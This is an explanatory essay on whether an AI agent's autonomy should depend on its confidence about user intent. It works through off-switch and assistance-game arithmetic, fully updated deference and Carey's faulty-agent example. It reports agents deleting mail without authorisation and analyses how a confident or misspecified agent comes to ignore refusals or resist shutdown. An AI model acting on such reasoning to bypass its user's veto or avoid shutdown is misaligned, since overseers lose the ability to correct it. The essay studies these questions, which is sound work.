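# Should an AI agent's permissions shrink as it grows more confident about what the user wants?

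## What the question asks

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can read files, send mail, book tables and run code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, which in everyday cases is the user. The principal's intent is what they want done, including any limits they haven't stated. Agents learn this intent mostly from short instructions in ordinary language and have to infer the rest, with varying confidence. Whoever designs or deploys an agent therefore has to decide how much its freedom to act should depend on that confidence.

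Agents' wrong inferences about what users want already cost people money. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes an investor who asked a personal assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he owed a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. If users had to spell everything out, though, they might as well do the job themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the rules the company writes for its models, describes agents as filling in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

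### The mailbox

A user gives an agent full access to a mailbox and tells it to "clear out the old newsletters". The agent finds 400 messages that seem to fit and must decide whether to delete them.

The instruction is ambiguous. "Clear out" could mean delete or archive, and "old" could mean last year's or last week's. Some of the 400 messages may be bulletins from a child's school, or mailings with a receipt at the bottom. Suppose that deletion is worth +10 to the user if they want it and −20 if they don't, and that doing nothing is worth 0. These numbers are illustrative, but it is realistic that a mistaken deletion would do more harm than a correct one does good, because the user can still delete the messages tomorrow but may never recover them once they are gone.

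In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her mail without asking. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she had to run to her computer. By her account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, the step in which an agent condenses a long working history to make room for more. On that account, the agent lost the instruction rather than misread it. An agent in that position has no reason to become less confident about what the user wants, because the instruction that should have lowered its confidence is gone.

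*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a milder case. Emily asks her agent to suggest which messages she could remove from her work inbox. The agent makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, so she has lost nothing important. On the scale above, this looks like a small gain. Zhang and colleagues still count it as a breach, because Emily asked for suggestions and kept the decision for herself. The payoffs in the example above are limited because they measure what happens to the mail but not who had the right to decide.

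### What an agent may do, and what it may do alone

A permission lets an agent perform one operation on a given object, such as deleting mail in one folder. The agent's autonomy is the share of its permitted operations that it may perform without asking first. The agent defers when it asks first, proposing an action and letting the principal allow or stop it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's access to tools as separate from its autonomy. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has little access and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for the user's feedback has a lot of access and little autonomy. Capability is different from both. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written at ExxonMobil,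 compare the agent with an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a signature first. They also allow that a less capable system may get more freedom if its scope is narrow enough.

Users seem to make the same distinction, though they seldom state it in their instructions. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that someone may authorise an agent to gather information but expect to make the consequential decisions themselves. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the system allowed it. The study recommends distinguishing what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

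"Shrink" can mean two things here. The agent can be permitted a narrower set of operations, such as acting on only the 400 newsletters instead of the whole mailbox. Or it can keep the same access but take fewer actions unsupervised. Access and freedom from supervision can also move in opposite directions. A user might limit the agent to the 400 messages and let it proceed without checking back, or might give it access to the calendar as well and require approval for every change.

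Autonomy measured as a share of permitted actions can rise even when the agent gains no new freedom to act alone. Suppose the mailbox holds 20,000 messages, and the agent may delete any of them but must ask about all except the 400 newsletters. It can act alone on 2% of what its permissions cover. If its permissions are limited to the newsletters, that share rises to 100%, but the agent can still delete only the same 400 messages without asking. A comparison of two rules should therefore include the number and kind of unsupervised actions as well as the percentage.

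Asking the user for permission also has drawbacks. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 permission systems, note that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. A user who faces 400 separate requests to delete a newsletter will probably stop reading them long before the end, and approvals given after that mean very little.

### Sure of what, and who is sure?

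The agent with the mailbox might be 99% confident that the delete commands will work but only 60% confident that the user wants the messages deleted. The first figure is its confidence in completing the task, and the second is its confidence about intent. An agent that reports a single number doesn't distinguish between them. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has agents report the two separately and uses the request "find me a shirt" to explain why this matters. An agent may have low confidence because the shop sells many similar shirts, in which case it should proceed carefully, or because the user named no colour or size, in which case it should ask.

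An agent may be unsure about facts it could look up, rather than about its own skill or the user's wishes. It could check whether the mail service keeps deleted messages for a month, for example, but not whether the user would miss the school bulletins. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated retail and airline service and found that 89.1% of the missing information lay in the world and 10.9% with the user. Failing to ask the user can still make a task fail. In one of their examples, a customer wants a "later" flight, and the agent retrieves the reservation and the available flights but books the wrong one because it never asks what "later" means. The user's share may well be larger for a private mailbox, since shops and airlines run on records and written policies. Whatever the split, a designer cannot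 tell from low overall confidence whether the agent should ask the user or check a fact.

A system can test whether an action obeys a written rule. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that no comparable test exists for whether an action does what the user wanted, and calls it a category error to treat intent as verifiable. There are only noisy stand-ins, such as the user's feedback. The +10 and −20 therefore assume a definite answer about what the user wanted, which in practice somebody has to reconstruct from what the user says afterwards.

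That also limits how well anyone can score an agent's confidence. The usual standard is calibration, which means that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims it makes at 90% confidence, 90% should be right. An agent that reports 70% for every clean-up request, and is right about 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell the good deletions from the bad. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right cases from wrong ones.

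The confidence in question may be the principal's confidence in the agent, or a trust level used by a separate checker, rather than the agent's own. Yue's agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her confidence rested on a record from an inbox where mistakes did not matter much. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a design for authorising an agent's actions one at a time, in which a policy engine grants a capability only if the agent's trust level reaches a threshold. The engine does not treat the agent's declared intent as proof of good behaviour, since the model supplies that declaration itself and untrusted text may have steered it.

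People who say that a good assistant earns more freedom usually mean that the employer becomes more confident in the assistant by watching the work. An assistant who says on the first day that he is certain what the employer wants has not yet earned that confidence, and a rule that gives him more freedom for saying so needs a separate justification.

### Three candidate rules

Under a rising rule, an agent gets more freedom as its confidence grows. The best short argument for this is that a confident agent needs less supervision. With the mailbox payoffs, the expected payoff from going ahead is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 for an agent that is 50% sure the user wants deletion, and +7 for one that is 90% sure. If the 90% is accurate, holding that agent back wastes the user's time.

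Mail programs tied autonomy to confidence long before language models. The mail assistant in Maes and Kozierok's *Learning Interface Agents* (1993) watched how its user handled messages and computed a confidence for each prediction. Above a "tell-me" threshold it offered a suggestion, and above a higher "do-it" threshold it acted without prior approval. The user set both thresholds, and could set a higher one for actions that were harder to reverse. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook that waited, asked or acted depending on the probability that the user wanted its help and on the costs and benefits of stepping in. In both programs, greater confidence led to more autonomy but not to any new access.

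Two largely unrelated arguments support a falling rule. One comes from computer security, where the principle of least privilege is to grant only the access a task needs. An agent that does not yet know which newsletters the user means may have to look through every folder. Once it knows, it needs only the 400 messages, so its access can shrink. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose short-lived grants fitted to the current task. Knowledge of the task, rather than confidence, justifies the narrower grant. An agent that is confident but mistaken will narrow its access to the wrong 400 messages, although it can then damage only those.

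The other argument concerns correction. Theorists study it with assistance games, models in which an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. The agent has its own reason to defer, because the person's yes or no gives it information about those preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that when an agent chooses whether to let a person switch it off, this reason shrinks to nothing as its uncertainty disappears. The argument therefore bears on corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept correction or shutdown without resisting. Anthropic asks for something close to corrigibility in its Claude models. The first quality it lists is that they should not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. If a confident agent has less reason of its own to accept correction, its principal should rely less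 on its goodwill and more on external limits.

Under a fixed rule, an agent's permissions don't depend on its confidence. Its authority comes from the principal, as in agency law. Zhang and colleagues quote the American Law Institute's definition, in which the principal "manifests assent" to the agent's acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Being able to delete files doesn't give an agent permission to delete them, and on this view neither does being certain that the owner would approve. Emily's agent broke this rule, however well it guessed, and agents broke it in 19.2% of the test runs by Zhang and colleagues.

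Even under a fixed rule, someone or something has to interpret what the user granted. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a system that takes an agent's authority only from the words of the user's request. The agent may read a file that the request names, but may delete it only if the request asks to remove, move or replace it. Argus uses a language model to read the request, then rejects any right beyond reading that the user's own words do not support. "Clear out the old newsletters" arguably asks for removal, but it names no message and gives no date, so deciding what it covers again requires estimating the user's intent. A fixed rule can keep the agent from widening its own authority partway through the job, but it does not remove the uncertainty about what the user authorized in the first place.

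The three rules are more compatible than their names suggest. A user could restrict the agent to the 400 newsletters once the task is clear, let it delete them without asking if it is confident enough, and bar it from everything else however confident it becomes. The narrower conflict is over whether the agent's certainty that the user wants the messages deleted can ever replace the user's approval. Defenders of the rising rule think it can above some level of confidence, while defenders of the fixed rule think it never can. Anyone persuaded by the argument from correction will be most reluctant to give up the user's veto when the agent is surest.

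## Working out when an agent has reason to defer

The argument from correction depends on the assumption that an agent unsure of its user's wishes benefits from letting the user decide. The mailbox example is simple enough that we can check this with arithmetic. The benefit depends on both how confident the agent is and how reliable the user's answers are. If the user is perfectly reliable, waiting is never a mistake, however confident the agent is.

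### Assistance games

Designers usually give an AI system an objective to pursue as well as it can, which goes wrong if they chose the objective badly. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for cleaning up dirt can score highest by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes that example from a textbook and proposes an alternative, later called assistance games.

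An assistance game has two players, a user and an agent, who share one payoff. The payoff depends on the user's preferences, θ, which the user knows from the start. The agent has only a probability for each possible value of θ, and it revises those probabilities as it observes what the user does. It doesn't adopt the user's tastes, so an agent that learns its user wants coffee every morning will make coffee without wanting any itself.

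In one of their examples, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The user first makes any two items, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the user slightly prefers staples. A user who ignored how the agent would respond would make two staples. The agent would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the user makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50. The game therefore gives the user a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, though its rules require neither.

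Teaching works only if the agent recognises it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the person should add a block at the side if they want shape A, but can add it at the side or on top if they want shape B. Suppose they want A and add the block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it treats this as weak evidence for A, since someone building B would make the same move half the time. If it began more than two-thirds sure of B, it still favours B and finishes the wrong shape, and the person had no better move available. A robot that began with the same belief, but assumes the person chose the move to inform it, reasons that someone who wanted B would have added the block on top, so it builds A.

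Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that an optimal agent needs to track only the state of the world and its own belief about θ. This makes assistance games useful for studying confidence, but it limits what they can settle about permission, because the game contains no grants of authority for the agent to consult. Emily, who asked her agent for suggestions and found messages deleted, could object within the game only if her preferences included making the decision herself.

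### Act, wait or switch off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce all this to a single decision. The agent has one action in mind and moves first, with three choices:

- It can act at once, without giving the user a chance to intervene. The user receives U, the value of the action to them, which may be negative.
- It can propose the action and wait. The user, who knows U, either allows the action and receives U, or stops it and receives 0.
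- It can switch itself off, which gives the user 0.

In the mailbox example, U is either +10 or −20, and the agent doesn't know which.

The gain from waiting, Δ, is the expected payoff of waiting minus the expected payoff of the better alternative. Write π(U) for the probability that the user allows an action worth U to them, and E for an average over the agent's beliefs. Then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

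The agent does best to wait if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it does best to act when E[U] is above zero and to switch off when E[U] is below zero.

The user's answer helps the agent only because it is correlated with U. If the user decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and zero. A random power cut that stopped the agent would have no expected benefit either, because it is also unrelated to U.

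### A user who never makes mistakes

A perfectly rational user allows the action when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Acting always yields U, and switching off always yields 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative in any single case, so it can't be worse on average, whatever the agent believes. This is the first part of the paper's Theorem 1. The second part is that Δ is strictly positive as long as the agent gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

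Waiting is better than acting by the amount of harm the user would prevent, and better than switching off by the amount of benefit the user would allow. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts.

If the agent is 80% sure that the user wants the messages deleted, acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the user stops the deletion in the other 20% of cases, so Δ is 4. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so Δ is 0.2. At 99.9% it is 0.02. Δ is largest, at about 6.7, when the agent is two-thirds sure, because acting then has an expected value of 0, the same as doing nothing.

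In the off-switch game with a perfect user, greater confidence brings Δ closer to zero but never below it, so even an agent that is 99.9% sure does slightly better by asking. People often summarise the game as showing that an agent defers while it is uncertain and stops once it is confident, which is wrong in this case. However, the game assumes that asking has no drawbacks, and even a small one could outweigh a gain of 0.02.

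In the off-switch game, the user's yes or no is free evidence. Decision theorists knew that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it long before anyone applied this result to off switches. I. J. Good proved it in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

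### A user who sometimes does

Real users misread prompts, forget what a folder contains and press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Only the car can work out what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the mailbox user gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, refusing 5% of the deletions they want and allowing 5% of those they don't. At 80% confidence, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 20 = 7.4, and Δ falls from 4 to 3.4. At 99% confidence, waiting is worth about 9.4 and acting 9.7, so Δ is about −0.3 and the agent expects to serve the user better by not asking.

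| Agent's confidence | Value of acting | Δ, perfect user | Δ, user wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

An agent has reason to defer only until it is about 97.4% confident that the user wants the messages deleted. If an agent that was 80% sure asks and hears "no", its confidence should drop to about 17%, so it would be glad it asked. An agent that was 99% sure should drop only to 84%, because a mistaken refusal of a welcome deletion is still more likely than a correct refusal of an unwelcome one. It would still expect deleting to be better than doing nothing, but by asking it has committed itself to stopping. At 97.4%, a "no" lowers the agent's confidence to two-thirds, where deleting and doing nothing are equally good, so above that level no answer from the user would change its mind.

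An agent that is completely certain what the user wants has nothing to learn by waiting for the user's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* shows in Corollary 1 that waiting is then optimal if and only if the user is rational. If the user is rational, the agent gets the same result whether it waits or follows its own best choice. If the user might get this decision wrong, the agent expects a worse result from waiting.

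Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found a similar pattern when a user gives a series of orders. The best possible agent obeys every order only if the user is rational. In their simulations with an imperfect user, the agent obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the user.

### Why the user's kind of mistake matters

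A flat 5% error rate is crude, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smoother model in which π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). The user is most likely to err when U is close to zero, and a larger β means more errors overall. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², their Theorem 2 states that

Δ = σ² E[π̇] − |μ| Pr(C)

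The variance σ² measures how uncertain the agent is. π̇ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the user becomes to allow an action as its value rises, so E[π̇] measures how well the user's answers track what is good for them. |μ| is how much the agent expects to gain by following its own best guess. C is the event that the user overrules that guess, and |μ| Pr(C) is what the agent would expect to lose if the user overruled it at random. The agent does better by waiting when the information in the user's answers is worth more than that loss.

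The formula comes from substituting a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U π(U)] = μ E[π] + σ² E[π̇], into the first part of the definition of Δ. The formula also shows how quickly confidence can weaken the reason to wait. With a perfect user and μ = 10, halving the standard deviation σ of the agent's belief from 10 to 5 cuts Δ, the gain from waiting, from about 0.83 to about 0.04.

The formula doesn't fit the mailbox, where U takes only two values. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, cover that case and any other, because they drop the assumptions about the shape of the agent's belief and the pattern of the user's errors. They show that the agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the user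 answers correctly in each of those two cases. Acting alone beats waiting exactly when the benefit that the user would wrongly refuse exceeds the harm that the user would rightly prevent. For a mailbox agent with confidence p, that means

p × 0.05 × 10 > (1 − p) × 0.95 × 20

which gives the 97.4%. If the user errs 1% of the time, deference lasts until about 99.5%. If the user errs 20% of the time, it ends at about 89%.

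Wrong refusals and wrong approvals affect the case for deferring differently. Suppose an overcautious user stops every unwelcome deletion but also refuses 10% of the welcome ones. The agent does better without this user once its confidence exceeds about 95%. A user worn down by prompts might instead allow every welcome deletion and 90% of the unwelcome ones. The agent never has a reason to bypass this user, because they never refuse anything they want, but they prevent so little harm that Δ at 80% confidence is 0.4 instead of 4. An agent can therefore keep asking for approval even though doing so prevents little harm, and a designer who only counts how often it asks would miss this.

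The probabilities in these formulas are also the agent's own estimates. An agent that thinks its user is wrong 20% of the time will stop deferring at 89% confidence, even if the user is actually wrong only 1% of the time. In the off-switch game, an agent can therefore stop deferring either because it becomes more confident about what the user wants or because it comes to trust the user's judgement less.

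### The price of extra doubt

A designer could make an agent more willing to defer by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but in a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this makes the agent less useful. In the model, a designer sells an agent to customers who value the same action differently. The agent gets a noisy reading of each customer's preference, and the designer can make it treat that reading as noisier than it is. Doing so raises Δ, the agent's incentive to defer. But the average payoff to customers is highest when the agent's uncertainty matches the evidence, and it falls as the designer adds more doubt.

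The loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from. An agent with only one action to propose can let the user approve or reject it. A mailbox agent that could delete newsletters, archive them, unsubscribe or set up a filter needs some idea of which the user would prefer. If it ignores good evidence and proposes deletion to someone who wanted the newsletters archived, the user stops it and still has a full inbox.

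A designer who wants an agent to keep deferring when the evidence is strong has to either accept a less useful agent or find a reason for deference that doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. A fixed rule that reserves some decisions for the user provides such a reason, but the agent will then sometimes ask when it already knows the answer.

### When the agent knows something the user doesn't

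The off-switch game assumes that the user knows U. In the mailbox example, the user knows which mail they care about, but only the agent has read the 400 messages. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that assistance games model the agent's ignorance of what the user wants but not the user's ignorance of what the agent knows.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adds that ignorance and finds that an agent can then have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational user. In the main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. Neither can tell the other. Running matching code scores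 +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Legacy code on 2.0 fails harmlessly and scores −1, but modern code on 1.0 crashes the computer and scores −5.

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and checks with the user only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The improvement comes from computers running version 1.0, where a user who couldn't see the code would have refused working legacy code for fear of a crash.

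One might expect a better-informed user to earn more deference. A second version of the example shows that this can fail. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows:

| Version (the user's information) | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

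If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best to ask every time, and the average payoff is 1. If the user can see the whole number, the agent does best to run type A without asking and to ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3. A user who sees the whole number knows to refuse type B on 1.0 and allow it on the other two versions, but can use that knowledge only if the agent asks only about type B. If the agent asked about type A as well, the user wouldn't know which type they were approving, and the average would be 7/6. So the agent does better to run type A without asking, even though this occasionally loses 2 on version 1.1.

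Garber and colleagues prove that the reverse can also happen, with less information making the agent defer less. They also prove that giving either side more information never lowers the payoff when both play as well as possible. How often an agent defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves its user. The proofs show that such cases exist in games with a single decision, a rational user and no penalty for asking, but not how common they are among real agents.

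Much of the trouble comes from the agent's inability to explain why it is asking. If it can tell the user everything it has observed, the two lose nothing when it always defers. A mailbox agent should therefore show the user the school bulletins and receipts, because a user who sees only "Delete 400 newsletters?" has to judge messages they haven't seen. Sharing only part of what the agent knows is less dependable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the agent can choose from makes it go from always asking to almost never asking.

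Other extensions make deference even harder to predict. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, the agent learns from its rewards when to ask, so its deference doesn't come from uncertainty about the user's preferences. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop put two agents under one human and found situations in which an agent prefers more supervision as the human becomes less rational.

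### From small games to working assistants

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only for toy problems, because an agent has to plan around everything it might come to believe about the user, and the possibilities multiply quickly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, but researchers still mostly studied small grids with around ten possible goals or fewer.

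Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A user builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The assistant gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the user's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

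With a simulated user, the resulting assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the user's own building actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, which had learned to predict users' actions and acted only when it was highly confident of the next one, built about 2%. The two assistants differed in their training as well as in their caution, so this result may not count against tying autonomy to confidence. A wrong block in this game also does little harm and is easy to remove, so guessing carries little risk.

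Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. An agent that treats the user's behaviour as evidence should do this. But the game has no off switch, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test whether the assistant would defer to the player on a high-stakes decision it was sure about.

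Language-model agents can approximate the same calculation without solving a whole game. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system in which a language model lists several things the user might mean and weighs how well each fits the conversation. The system predicts how the user would answer a question under each reading and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement is enough to justify bothering the user. On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that always asked.

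Language models played the users in these tests, so the results show that the method works with simulated users who answer sensibly. On question-answering tasks where users could correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Skipping the question makes sense for an answer the user can reject, but not for a message they can't recover. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models, which decided when to ask. These models generally asked for fewer clarifications when they put more effort into reasoning.

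## Checking what happens to deference as confidence grows

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the agent's confidence is fixed at the start. A working agent grows more confident as it watches what its user keeps, deletes and refuses. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on assistance games (originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL), examines three assumptions behind the off-switch result: that the game happens once, that the person is rational, and that giving feedback is no burden. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that resists correction. In the mailbox example, the user's errors weakened the agent's reason to ask. Repeated rounds let the agent learn, which may remove that reason altogether.

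### An agent that has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and includes a short debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*.

In the post's example, an agent thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips and someone rushes to switch it off, so it rules those out. If it guesses between the other two, it has an even chance of being right. If it lets people switch it off, they will make what they want themselves, though probably less of it. Allowing the shutdown is better than guessing if people can make more than half of what the agent could make if it knew what they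 wanted. With thousands of possibilities left, people would need to make only a tiny fraction of that amount, so deference looks secure.

But the agent can also stay on, find out whether people want the red paperclips or the yellow staples, and then make them. That beats both guessing and switching off. In steps:

1. The agent defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't.
2. It can learn this from them, by asking or by watching what they do.
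3. Once it has learned all it can, their decisions tell it nothing new, so it has no reason left to defer.
4. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it expects to do better later with what it will have learned.

Russell objected that an agent should never become absolutely certain of something false. A Bayesian agent, which revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, can approach certainty without reaching it if it rules nothing out at the start. Yudkowsky answered that the agent stops investigating, even without certainty, once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering. The mailbox arithmetic supports Yudkowsky, since an agent whose user errs 5% of the time has no reason to ask once its confidence reaches 97.4%. If questions are a burden, the effect is similar even when the user never errs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,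 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if answering burdens the person at all, an agent with no uncertainty will always avoid supervision.

Russell's objection to the fourth step is stronger. Staying on to gather information is an action, and people may not want it if, for example, the agent is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. An agent that is unsure about this should propose staying on and wait, as it would with any other action. If the user never makes mistakes and asking has no drawback, the agent loses nothing by proposing. The fourth step therefore holds only if the user might switch the agent off by mistake or asking has some drawback.

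An agent that has lost its reason to defer does little harm if it has correctly learned what the user wants. A mailbox agent that knows exactly which newsletters its user wants to delete can ignore a mistaken refusal without damaging the mail, although it takes the decision away from the user. But an agent that has settled on a wrong belief will dismiss a correct refusal as a mistake. The agent reasons the same way and reports the same confidence in both cases, so the user can't tell from its confidence whether it is right.

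Russell also thought that a small error might not matter. If the agent's final goal gives people 99.9% of what the right goal would have given them, they are still far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. That is true, but Russell is measuring the error by its result, and a small omission in what the agent considers can have a large result. A mailbox agent might be right about 395 newsletters and wrong about five that contain receipts, and those five may be the only ones the user would have needed.

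### Errors that more evidence doesn't correct

Evidence does correct many errors. Suppose a mailbox agent is 99% sure the user wants the messages deleted and thinks the user answers wrongly 5% of the time. Its confidence falls to 84% after one refusal, about 22% after a second and about 1% after a third. An agent that began at 100% would stay there even after a thousand refusals, and would have to treat each one as the user's mistake.

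Leaving a possibility out of the agent's model has the same effect as setting a probability to 100%, which few designers would do on purpose. Such an omission is a form of misspecification, a false assumption in the agent's model of the person or their possible preferences. Suppose the model describes newsletters by sender, age and how often the user opens them, but not by whether they contain a receipt. The agent then can't consider that the user wants to keep a newsletter for its receipt, no matter how many such newsletters the user rescues.

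A false assumption about the person can do similar harm even if the agent has the right goal on its list. Someone who always refuses deletions may want to keep their mail, or may want it gone and always press the wrong button. Both explanations fit every refusal equally well, so the agent can't learn anything from the refusals without assuming something about the user's errors. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a general result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an agent can learn nothing about what a person values without assumptions about how that person is irrational. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the problem in their block-building example can arise whenever every best move towards one goal also suits another, even if the person never makes a mistake.

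*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that an agent in an assistance game can be unsure which preferences a person has, but not whether those preferences are consistent. A user who wants an empty inbox on Monday and a complete archive on Friday may have no settled preference for the agent to discover, but the agent will still infer one from the evidence.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates the effect of a single programming error. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which, and they tell the agent what to do. Nine in ten agents are programmed correctly. In the tenth, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the agent values the risky action at 2 or 54.

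The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In one game out of twenty, this loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game scores more than 2, so the average is negative however the person plays.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the agent can decide whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the button. But if the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the button, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the agent disobeys. A correct agent then yields 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. This gain disappears if the agent can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work.

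The faulty agent has the payoffs wrong, so it can ignore the person even when it is completely unsure whether the risky action is the kind worth 2 or the other kind. Monitoring its uncertainty would not reveal the fault. The theorems about deference don't cover this agent, since they assume that the agent's beliefs about what the person values are correct given the evidence. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid it.

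Some defenders of assistance games accept all this but deny that it counts against building uncertainty into agents. They argue that an agent refuses to shut down when it expects to serve people better by continuing. Shutting it down would be a mistake if it is right, and if it is wrong, the fault lies in its starting assumptions or its reasoning, which could cause problems in almost any design. Critics reply that corrigibility was supposed to protect people when an agent had learned the wrong values, so it offers little protection if it works only when the agent has learned the right ones. Making the agent more capable may not help, because its starting assumptions partly determine what it would count as a mistake.

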